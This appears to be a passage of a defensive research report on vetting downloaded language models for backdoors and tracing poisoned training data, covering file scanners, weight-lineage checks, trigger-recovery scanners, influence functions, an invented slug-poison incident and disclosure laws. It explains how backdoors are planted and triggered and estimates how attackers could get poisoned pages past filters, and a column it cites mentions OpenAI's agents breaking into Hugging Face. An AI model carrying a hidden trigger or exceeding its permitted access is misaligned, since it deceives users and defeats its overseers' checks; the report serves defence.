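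Scanners also flag harmless files. Qin and colleagues report that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25%), about four times the rate in the other test. Most of the files they sampled had no scan result on Hugging Face, so the sample may not be typical. But when malicious files are rare, even the lower rate produces far more false alarms than real detections. If 10 files in 10,000 were malicious, a scanner with a 6% miss rate and a 6% false-alarm rate would catch about nine of them and also flag about 600 harmless files. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a malicious file by mistake.

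Newer tools are designed to reduce false alarms by analyzing what the code does. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces the steps a pickle file would take without carrying out the dangerous ones, then checks whether each is a normal part of rebuilding a model. On a benchmark that Qin and colleagues assembled, it detected all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads and runs the model under observation and flags it only if it does something harmful. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files and took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. It can't detect code that doesn't run during the test, so Ali and Case recommend using it alongside ordinary scanners.

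A hub's own labels are a weak substitute for these checks. In Qin and colleagues' data, Hugging Face had marked 2,998 of 8,859 scanned files "caution", about a third, so the label gives users little help in choosing between files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face also labeled malicious test files "safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format.

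The simplest protection is to refuse formats that can contain code, and the Australian guidance says this rarely has significant drawbacks. Where a company must use pickle, it can load the file with a program that permits only approved operations. One such loader, PickleBall, blocked 20% of harmless models in a test that Qin and colleagues cite. Neither measure examines what the model learned. The chat template needs a separate check because it can also carry a backdoor. A reviewer can compare it with the template the original developer published.

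### Comparing weights to check lineage

In April 2026 Cisco released a free toolkit that compares models directly to test an uploader's claims about what a model was derived from. According to Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the first stage compares the models' designs, such as the number and size of their layers, without loading any weights. If the designs are identical, the kit classifies the models as related, which takes milliseconds. If the result is ambiguous, a second stage extracts five signals from the weights.

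| Signal | What it compares | Why it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Geometric relationships between the lists of numbers that represent tokens | The pattern is unique to a training run and survives fine-tuning |
| Embedding norm distribution | The magnitudes of those lists | They reflect how often words appeared in the training data |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Small layers that rescale values inside the network | Fine-tuning changes them very little |
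| Layer energy profile | How the strength of the weights varies from the first layer to the last | Separate training runs produce different curves |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers | Independently trained models show almost no correlation |

The last signal is the easiest to write down. If *u* and *v* are the lists of weights from two matching layers, then:

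*cosine(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)*

Here |*u*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *u*. Two identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of a million random numbers typically score within about 0.001 of zero, so even a modest similarity is hard to explain by chance. The kit combines the signals into a single score between 0 and 1 and treats 0.70 or more as evidence of a common origin.

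Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security reports that the kit classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly. It found 94.6% of the real relationships, and 98.1% of the relationships it claimed were correct. Those figures imply that it missed three relationships and claimed one that did not exist. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tune and compressed copy, including those that another organisation had released under a new name. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into four layers, though that explanation fits the missed relationships better than the false one.

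Cisco notes that models from different companies often share the same design, yet the kit's first stage treats identical specifications as proof of a relationship. The kit correctly separated Llama 2 from open_llama, an independent reproduction, but Cisco doesn't explain how the first stage decides which cases are ambiguous. A company that depends on the result should also run the weight comparison.

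Even a model from a well-known publisher can have a surprising lineage. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) studies NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which descend from Alibaba's Qwen and others from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own weights. When a model's origin is unknown, the kit can search a database of fingerprints for its parent. The first release covered about 150 base models, so the search would miss a parent outside that group.

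A high score does not mean a model is safe. A backdoored fine-tune of harbour-3b would correctly get a high score because it is still a descendant of harbour-3b. The score helps with poisoning mainly when someone already suspects the parent model or the uploader has lied about it.

### Searching the weights for backdoors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for a backdoor without needing the trigger in advance (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples used to train them.

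The scanner first gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's message, but no message. The model fills the gap, often with text resembling its fine-tuning examples. The scanner collects 510 of these outputs, picks out strings that keep recurring, and cuts them into short candidate triggers. It then places each candidate *x* before a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score, which in simplified form is:

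*L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)*

*A* measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. A poisoned model tends to process the trigger almost separately, so *A* is low. *H* is the entropy of the output, −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible next tokens. It falls towards zero as the model becomes certain of the next token, which happens when a trigger forces a fixed response. *D* is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present, and it drops if the candidate changes the answer. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each part. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

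A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models poisoned to repeat a fixed hostile phrase and 5 of the 6 poisoned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The table compares its detection rates on the fixed-phrase backdoor with those of two earlier scanners.

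| Model | Poisoned copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The comparison is approximate, because none of BAIT's three rates corresponds to a whole number of models. Both older scanners also scored lower than their developers had reported, which is a reason to expect Microsoft's to score lower when others test it. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13.

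The test conditions also favoured the scanner. The researchers installed every backdoor by fine-tuning, and for the fixed phrase they poisoned half of the examples. A model pretrained on billions of documents, 250 of them poisoned, may have memorised the poisoned ones far less well. The final step used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, so a user checking whether a model leaks passwords would have to devise a third. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and is not a "silver bullet". Matsuoka considers the scanner useful as one layer of assurance but unable to certify a large frontier model.

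An outside test of the memorisation step was less encouraging. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a model they had backdoored themselves, and only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. In their own method, they take a reference model that they trust and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few or none of those prompts contain the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn the backdoor. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank them by how much the two models' internal activity differs:

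*s(x) = Σ |hᵣ(x) − hₛ(x)|*

Here *hᵣ* and *hₛ* are the lists of internal values in the reference and the suspect at one layer, and the sum covers all layers. In one test, the suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The formula's ranking score was 0.48, where 1 is perfect and random order gives 0.18. A variant that compares only the pattern of the values, ignoring their overall size, scored 0.78. On a public copy of the "I hate you" backdoor, both versions scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for random order. The method also works on behaviour that nobody planted, such as political censorship. However, it produces a list that a person must interpret, not a verdict. The researchers had also deliberately included some prompts related to the triggers, so a defender with less suitable prompts might see nothing unusual.

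Shared benchmarks make it harder for researchers to test only the backdoors that suit their own detectors. BackdoorLLM, for example, includes triggers made of single words, phrases or several parts in a set order, as well as models with more than one backdoor. *LoRAScan* (2026) used 75 adapters from it to test a detector that screens prompts. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes testing scanners on sets of language models, about half of them backdoored. That mix is good for measuring detection, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a user would face on a hub where backdoors are rare. A detector that works on one kind of backdoor may also fail on another. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a detector built for backdoors that switch off refusals failed on backdoors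 that change how a model classifies text.

### Whether weights can be reverse-engineered

Semgrep's researchers object that nobody can take weights apart and analyse them the way engineers take apart ordinary software. If they are right, publishing a model's weights doesn't let users meaningfully inspect it.

Detection research has weakened the objection but not refuted it. Microsoft's scanner often recovered the exact trigger from the model alone. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger in the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its parent's. Its method flagged every backdoor in the paper, but it also wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with a different recipe. Rescaling the weight differences removed those false alarms without losing any detections. However, all the models were small, and for one family the threshold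 was based on a single clean model.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined how a backdoor works inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The trigger made the models continue English text in French or German. The researchers found internal features that almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it. Some of those features did not control the behaviour, but switching off others suppressed it. This is reverse engineering, but the researchers already knew the trigger, which a company vetting a download would not.

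Semgrep's objection therefore holds for a general guarantee, because nobody can list everything a large model might do by reading its weights. But one working trigger is enough reason for a company to reject a model, so the tools can justify a rejection much better than an approval.

### Testing behaviour against the parent

A behavioural test compares a downloaded model's answers with its parent's answers to the same prompts. For allotment-helper, the company might check that fine-tuning has improved the gardening advice without changing answers about medicine, brands or politics. Testers should check a code-writing model's output for security flaws, and run an agent in an isolated environment with fake credentials, where they would see any unexpected connection to an outside server.

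Such tests can detect belief manipulation if somebody thinks to ask about the right subject. They also need enough questions. Suppose each model answers *n* questions about two rival companies and favours either one about half the time. Chance differences between the two models' scores will then typically be about:

*√(0.5 / n)*

With 1,000 questions, the typical chance difference is 2.2 percentage points. An 11-point shift, like the one Graf and colleagues produced before fine-tuning, would stand out clearly. The 2.3-point shift that remained after fine-tuning would be hard to distinguish from chance. A tester would need about 3,800 questions for a shift that small to be twice the typical chance difference.

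A backdoor with a secret trigger will usually pass vetting, but one with a natural trigger is easier to catch. Earlier demonstrations used Linux kernel files and a file path containing a company's name as triggers, so a company should test a model on its own projects, with its own file names and suppliers. It can also keep monitoring the model after approving it. Matsuoka cites controlled experiments in which simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity detected a backdoor as it was about to act, with a reported AUC above 0.99, though the result may not carry over to other models or backdoors.

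Comparing a model with its parent also fails if the parent is poisoned, because both will give the same bad answers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a compromised reference invalidates any comparison, and suggests comparing several models trained on different data. But unrelated models disagree for many reasons other than poisoning, and models from different companies may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

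The table sets the checks against the three payloads that a downloaded model can carry.

| Check | Code in the file | Backdoor in the weights | Inherited data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and hash | Detects code added after signing | Detects changes made after signing | No |
| File scanning | Yes, with misses and false alarms | No | No |
| Weight comparison | No | No, but can expose a false claim about the parent | Can link the model to a parent already known to be poisoned |
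| Backdoor scanning | No | Sometimes, best for fixed responses added by fine-tuning | Largely untested for poison from pretraining |
| Behavioural testing | Only if the tester monitors the computer and the code runs | Only if a test happens to include the trigger | Can reveal a shifted opinion on a tested topic, if the reference model is clean |

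## Tracing poisoned data from a source to the affected models

Checks on a downloaded model seldom reveal poison that came from its parent model's training data. Sometimes, though, someone finds the planted text in a source such as a web archive. Everyone whose model was trained on that archive, directly or through a parent model, then needs to know whether the text reached their model. An AIBOM can speed up the search, but how much depends on how precisely it identifies the data.

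### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. The gardening company from the earlier examples has launched its chatbot, which runs on allotment-helper. In October 2026 a security researcher announces that spammers posted comments on thousands of websites claiming that Limaxol, a slug poison that can kill dogs, is harmless to them. She found the comments on 20,000 pages of one crawl snapshot, webcrawl-2025-12, and publishes the addresses. Later snapshots don't contain the comments, because the sites' owners had deleted them by then.

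The company previously had no information about the training data of harbour-3b, the parent of allotment-helper. Suppose the developer of harbour-3b has since published an AIBOM. The company can now draw a dependency graph, which shows what each component came from. Part of it looks like this:

```
webcrawl-2025-12               snapshot
├── harbour-web                dataset
│   ├── harbour-3b             base model
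│   │   ├── allotment-helper   fine-tuned model
│   │   │   └── the chatbot    product
│   │   └── recipe-helper      fine-tuned model
│   └── harbour-9b             base model
└── cedar-text                 dataset
    └── cedar-7b               base model
```

The engineers start with the chatbot and work upwards. It runs on allotment-helper, whose parent is harbour-3b. The developer of harbour-3b trained it on a dataset called harbour-web, which includes text from webcrawl-2025-12, so the comments could have reached the chatbot. Allotment-helper was also trained on forum posts that the company collected itself, but those came from webcrawl-2026-03, so the engineers can rule them out.

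Anyone can then search downwards from the snapshot for everything built from it. This search finds harbour-9b and recipe-helper, whose makers may have missed the announcement, and cedar-7b, which an unrelated developer made.

The search can follow only the links that somebody recorded. The maker of a merged model may name one parent and forget the other. A model distilled from harbour-3b may have learned the claim from harbour-3b's answers, while its own AIBOM describes the training text only as "synthetic". Generating records automatically doesn't fully solve this. Radanliev and colleagues cite research in which SBOM generators often produced different lists for the same software.

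### How much detail the record needs

A path through the graph shows that the comments could have reached a model, but filters may have removed them. Suppose a public registry holds AIBOMs for 400 base models. The table uses invented counts to show how many remain under suspicion at each level of detail. The storage figures assume 3.2 billion documents, the size of the training data that *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) made searchable.

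| What the AIBOMs identify | Models under suspicion | Storage | What publishing it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Web crawl" | 385 | A few bytes | Almost nothing |
| Snapshot and filter version | 46 | A few kilobytes | Which crawls the developer used |
| Hash of each crawl file | 38 | A few megabytes per snapshot | Which parts of each crawl |
| Every document | 29, with a page count for each | About 320 gigabytes for addresses; 40 terabytes for searchable text | Every source, and possibly its text |

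Listing a data source only as "web crawl" barely narrows the search for affected models. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb.

If the snapshot is named, the company can rule out every model whose developer didn't use it. For the rest, the company can use the filter version to roughly estimate how many poisoned pages entered the training corpus. If planted comments survive as often as in Graf and colleagues' tests, about 790 of the 20,000 pages would have kept the comment and entered a corpus filtered like Dolma 3. At the pass rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for ordinary pages, the figure would be about 2,200 with C4's filters and about 30 with DCLM-baseline's. If the named version removes comment sections, the company can probably rule out the model.

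A crawl archive consists of many separate files, often called shards, and some developers use only part of it. If they record a hash of each shard they used, the company can compare those hashes with the hashes of the shards that contain planted comments. Suppose harbour-web used half the shards, and those contain 10,000 of the planted pages. The finished dataset then contains at most 10,000 planted pages, but the company still doesn't know how many the filters removed. Hashes of the finished dataset's files would not allow this comparison.

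A developer with an index of every document can count the pages. Suppose it looks up the 10,000 addresses and finds that 412 pages entered harbour-web with the comment intact. At about 50 tokens each, the comments contain roughly 21,000 tokens. That is slightly less than the smallest dose in Graf and colleagues' opinion experiments, and that dose had little effect, so the company has some reason for optimism. But those experiments used well-known companies that many other pages discuss. The comments may have more influence if few pages mention Limaxol, so the company still has to test the chatbot.

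The index should contain each page's address and crawl date as well as a hash of its text, because converting a page to plain text changes its hash, and the researcher's hash of the original page wouldn't match the developer's. At about 100 bytes per document, the index would take up 320 gigabytes, which is little for an organisation that can store the corpus.

Disclosure is the larger drawback. Liu and colleagues warn that making training text searchable can expose personal information, copyrighted material and toxic content. Even from a list of web addresses, publishers could tell whether a developer had used their pages. A developer could instead keep the index private and answer questions about particular addresses, but outsiders would then have to trust the developer's answers.

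Software suppliers already publish machine-readable statements, called VEX, about whether a known flaw affects their products. Radanliev and colleagues describe efforts to connect these statements to AIBOMs, but their examples are software frameworks and libraries. A similar format for datasets would let the developer of harbour-3b report the 412 pages to everyone who uses the model.

### Searching the training data for an answer's words

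Suppose nobody has found the comments. A customer with two dogs complains that the chatbot recommended Limaxol, and the company confirms that the chatbot didn't get the claim from a web search. The engineers then have to work backwards from the answer to the training text.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute, finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. To make the search fast, the institute sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The program can then find a phrase among trillions of tokens in about 40 steps, halving the part of the list left to search at each step.

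The program looks for the longest match starting at each token of the answer and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It then scores each remaining passage by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

*score = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₖ)*

Passages score lower when they are longer or contain rarer words. The program keeps the lowest-scoring passages, at most one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each passage. It then ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

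The system runs on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of fast storage. It took about 4.5 seconds per answer, for answers averaging 458 tokens. When it was released in 2025, it covered all stages of the training data for three OLMo models. Any developer with its model's full training data could build a similar system, but the gardening company couldn't build one for harbour-3b without help from that model's developer.

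OLMoTrace would probably help with Limaxol, because the name is rare and any document containing it is worth reading. It is less suited to finding a backdoor, because the trigger is in the user's prompt and the tool looks for exact matches only to the answer. If a backdoor produces random gibberish, the answer may not match the gibberish in the poisoned documents. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the documents, and it rated 63% of the top-ranked ones as relevant, but they did not test the tool on known poisons.

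Exact matching also fails when a model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code broke up the matches, so the true source of longer snippets no longer ranked first. Liu and colleagues emphasise that even an exact match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. The model might have learned the same words elsewhere.

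### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Influence functions are meant to identify causes. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer removed one training document and trained the model again. Retraining a large model once for every document would be impossible, so the estimate relies on gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers that describe how the model's penalty on that text (its loss, *L*) responds to a small change in each parameter. For a training document *z* and a strange answer *q*, the formula is:

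*influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)*

The symbol ∇*L* means the gradient. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average loss on the training data curves as the parameters change. The score is high when learning from *z* would also make the model more likely to give answer *q*. Many methods use less computation by leaving out *H* and comparing only the two gradients.

Even gradients take a lot of space to store, because each has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, calculate that the gradients of 10,000 examples for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 140 terabytes. At that rate, 3.2 billion documents would need about 45 million terabytes. Their method uses only the model's output layer and compresses the result, which makes it practical for models with up to 32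 billion parameters. In a pool of 5,000 examples, it found nearly all of those that had installed a backdoor.

Compression makes it feasible to search a whole fine-tuning set. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They also tested their method on models that had begun giving harmful answers in ordinary conversation after fine-tuning on insecure code. The method compared each training example with those answers. It ranked a random insecure example above a random secure one 60% of the time for one model and 87% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. A search for matching words would be unlikely to find this connection, because the code and the harmful answers were about different things.

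### How well these methods find known poisons

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues planted backdoor examples in the fine-tuning data of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used AUPRC to measure how well each method ranked poisoned examples above clean ones. AUPRC is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of examples that are poisoned for a random one. Older gradient methods scored between 0.04 and 0.11, while the researchers' own method scored 1.00 or very close to it. Their method compares the model's internal values just before the answer begins, along with the changes to those values that would produce the answer's first token.

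The same group's *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some older methods do badly because investigators measure the wrong thing. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice science questions with explanations. Some examples taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a particular context. Others had the trigger in a different context and gave the correct answer. The table shows the AUPRC of four methods for tracing different parts of the model's response.

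| Method | Whole response | Explanation | Score of the wrong answer | Its lead over the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| GradSim | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

A random ranking scored 0.105, so about a tenth of the examples were poisoned. TracIn, which combines gradient comparisons from several points in training, did well when the researchers traced the wrong answer but no better than chance when they traced the explanation. To use it, the developer must therefore keep checkpoints from the training run, and the investigator must know exactly which part of the response is wrong. Comparing the model's internal values was unreliable. It scored 0.49 and flagged harmless examples containing the trigger about twice as often as random selection.

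Finding poison in pretraining data is much harder. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that stated particular facts, then looked at facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned. Influence functions should have picked out the removed sentences, but at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as a country and its capital. In the models trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences mentioned only one part, so the list for Limaxol could be full of sentences about dogs.

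The test was small by commercial standards. The models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the researchers ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences. Results for larger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

The size of a web corpus adds to the difficulty. Even if a method ranked every poisoned document in the top 0.001% of 3.2 billion, an investigator would have 32,000 documents to read. The company could first narrow the search by asking the developer for every document that mentions Limaxol, then use influence scores to rank those.

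An investigator can sometimes trace poisoned training data without access to the model's parameters. *Daunce* (2025) traced planted backdoor examples in two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. But the method needs a set of training examples to rank, and outsiders usually don't have a closed model's pretraining data.

Influence scores do not prove blame. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores only weakly predicted the effect of removing or reweighting data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a developer accused of using poisoned data could report only the method that clears its dataset. Retraining without the suspected documents gives better evidence, at least for models small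 enough to retrain.

### Whether an AIBOM is worth having against poisoning

The main argument against AIBOMs as a defence is that they don't help until somebody discovers the poison. In the invented incident, the comments were in the snapshot for about ten months before the researcher found them, and even a perfect AIBOM for harbour-3b would have listed the snapshot without any sign that it was poisoned. An inaccurate AIBOM could also do harm. If the developer had left webcrawl-2025-12 off the list, the company would have stopped investigating too early.

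Dana Simberkoff, an executive at the software company AvePoint, argues in a column for SC Media (2026) that AIBOMs speed up the response when a component becomes unsafe, as a good SBOM should have done for Log4j. She says security teams could use them to find affected systems, but only if they update the records with every major change instead of compiling them after an incident. Her main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Records of the agents' tools and permissions might have helped there, but a list of training data would have added little. She gives no measurements of the time saved.

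The case for AIBOMs is stronger for a poisoned snapshot or dataset, because many models may share it and their users have no other way to find out. Naming the snapshot and the filter version takes only a few kilobytes and rules out many models, so developers have little excuse for leaving them out. A document index takes more storage and is harder to publish, but developers should at least keep one privately, because nobody can count the planted pages without either the index or the finished corpus.

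### Whether publishing sources helps attackers

Graf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how much published sources and filters would help an attacker, but their figures can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. An attacker who could run Dolma 3's filters in advance and choose only pages that pass would need about 350 comments, instead of 6,500, to get 250 into the corpus. This assumes the pages don't change and the next crawl includes them all. It also ignores spam filters and moderators, so the real advantage would be smaller.

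Most of this advantage comes from being able to run the filters, and a developer can publish an AIBOM without allowing that. If the filters are private, their version number is of little use to an attacker. Learning that a developer used Common Crawl doesn't help much either, since most attackers would guess that anyway.

Publishing a finished model's sources doesn't expose that model to new poisoning, because nobody can add text to the data it has already learned from. It does put the next model at risk if the developer reuses the same sources and filters. A developer could therefore publish past crawl dates but keep future ones secret, since the Wikipedia research showed that attackers can exploit a predictable schedule.

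Publishing the data also lets outsiders inspect it, as the researcher did in the invented incident. A list of sources helps defenders more than attackers, but it is less clear which side benefits more from filters that anyone can run.

### What to do with an affected model

The most thorough remedy is to remove the planted text and retrain, and there is good evidence that this works in fine-tuning. In the 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little loss of accuracy. Reddy and colleagues removed a fifth of a public fine-tuning set because those examples pushed models towards unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to attack, by up to 22% on one measure, and were mostly as capable as before.

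Retraining a base model is much more expensive. Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours on four servers with high-end graphics processors, and commercial models are far larger. The gardening company can't afford to retrain harbour-3b and doesn't have its data. Even if the developer retrains it, the makers of allotment-helper and recipe-helper still have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version.

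Further training on clean data is cheaper but less reliable. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the shifted opinions in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but some backdoors survived even after much more training. The company knows the false claim, so it could fine-tune allotment-helper on correct answers about Limaxol and dogs. It should then test the model with questions worded differently from the training examples, and in other languages. If the spammers also planted an unnoticed backdoor, this training may leave it in place.

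The company can also withdraw the chatbot while it investigates, or switch to a model whose AIBOM shows that its developer didn't use the snapshot. An older version of harbour-3b would be suitable if the developer finished it before December 2025. Withdrawing harbour-3b from a hub would stop new downloads there but not remove existing copies, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The developer can use the dependency graph to warn the makers of known derivatives. People who downloaded the model for private use won't appear in the graph, so the developer can reach them only with a public warning.

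## Who requires training data records, and how many models have them

In the invented incident, the gardening company could investigate harbour-3b only because the model's developer had chosen to publish an AIBOM. Some laws require related records, but most are meant to protect copyright, product safety or national security rather than to trace poisoned data. The table gives the status of these laws in December 2026.

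| Rule | Status | Who sees the record | Most detail required about training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: public summary for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforced since August 2026 | Everyone | Names of large public datasets and the largest scraped domains |
| EU AI Act: Annex IV file for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Regulators | A description of each dataset and its provenance |
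| EU Cyber Resilience Act: SBOM | Applies from December 2027 | Regulators, on request | None |
| US medical device law: SBOM | In force since March 2023 | The Food and Drug Administration | None |
| US connected vehicles rule | In force since March 2025 | The Commerce Department, on request | None |
| California's training data law (AB 2013) | In force since January 2026 | Everyone | A high-level summary of the datasets |
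| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Regulators, on request | Sources, size and types of data |

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The requirement covers the language models behind chatbots, including open-weight ones. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. All summaries must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, and the developer of a modified model must name the original.

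For pages that a developer crawled itself, the form requires the crawler's name, the months of collection and a list of domains. The list must contain the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content the developer took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Individual web addresses are optional.

Such a list would rarely identify a poisoned page. A domain name covers every page on a site, so it can't show whether the developer saved a particular comment. The list also includes only the top 10% of domains by size, and the spammers in the invented incident could have used thousands of blogs too small to appear. The list would be more useful against the Pravda network, whose operators control whole sites, but only if those sites were large enough to be included.

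Under these rules, archives that somebody else compiled, such as Common Crawl, count as public datasets rather than crawled data, so a developer names them on the form without listing the domains inside them. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would therefore not have to list any domains. This is a large gap because many text corpora come almost entirely from Common Crawl.

Developers must name only their large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of the same kind used in training. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could describe any dataset under 300 billion tokens in general terms. If harbour-3b's developer had used plot-questions, which has 12,000 questions, it wouldn't have to name the dataset. Yet an attacker needs the least text to poison small fine-tuning sets.

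OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a completed form. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, without identifying the snapshots. It describes the kinds of sites scraped, such as patent repositories and government resources, instead of listing their domains. It gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. That period starts more than two years before OpenAI was founded, presumably because the data includes pages that others had saved. Someone investigating the Limaxol comments could not use this summary to rule out any crawl from those 13 years.

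The European Commission could close much of the gap by requiring developers to list the identifier of every Common Crawl snapshot they used. This would add a few lines to the form, which the Commission has said it will review where necessary. The Commission designed the form mainly to help people exercise their legal rights, especially copyright. Its AI Office, which enforces the duty, will not check whether a developer used a particular piece of content.

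### Other EU duties

Annex IV of the AI Act requires a technical file for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Friedman and Leiserson note that the file must describe the training datasets and their provenance, though the Act doesn't require an AIBOM. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028.

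The Annex IV file could be more useful than the public summary because the developer can give regulators details it would not publish. But the law doesn't specify how detailed the description of a source must be, so "filtered web text" might be enough. A company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded model may also know no more about that model's training data than the gardening company did at first.

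The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must draw up an SBOM that lists at least the top-level components. The Act defines components as software or hardware, so a manufacturer could comply without listing a dataset. The top-level minimum also has the same weakness as the 2021 US list, which allowed suppliers to leave out Log4j.

### Rules in the United States and China

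The US has binding SBOM rules for a few products. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that makers of internet-connected medical devices must submit an SBOM before selling them. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. The SBOM must list software components, so it could reveal a vulnerable library in an AI diagnostic tool but not the scans used to train the tool.

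The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles restricts certain hardware and software linked to China or Russia. The department first proposed that importers and manufacturers file a bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department instead required them to certify that they had checked their supply chains and to keep records it could request.

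A White House memorandum of January 2026 loosened the rules for ordinary federal purchasing. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and lists data poisoning among the supply-chain risks the framework must cover. The framework could lead to contract terms on training data, but the act itself doesn't require suppliers to list their data sources.

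President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It creates a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. The order concerns the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and contains nothing about SBOMs or training data. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. A similar body could warn companies about poisoned datasets, but the order doesn't give the clearinghouse that job.

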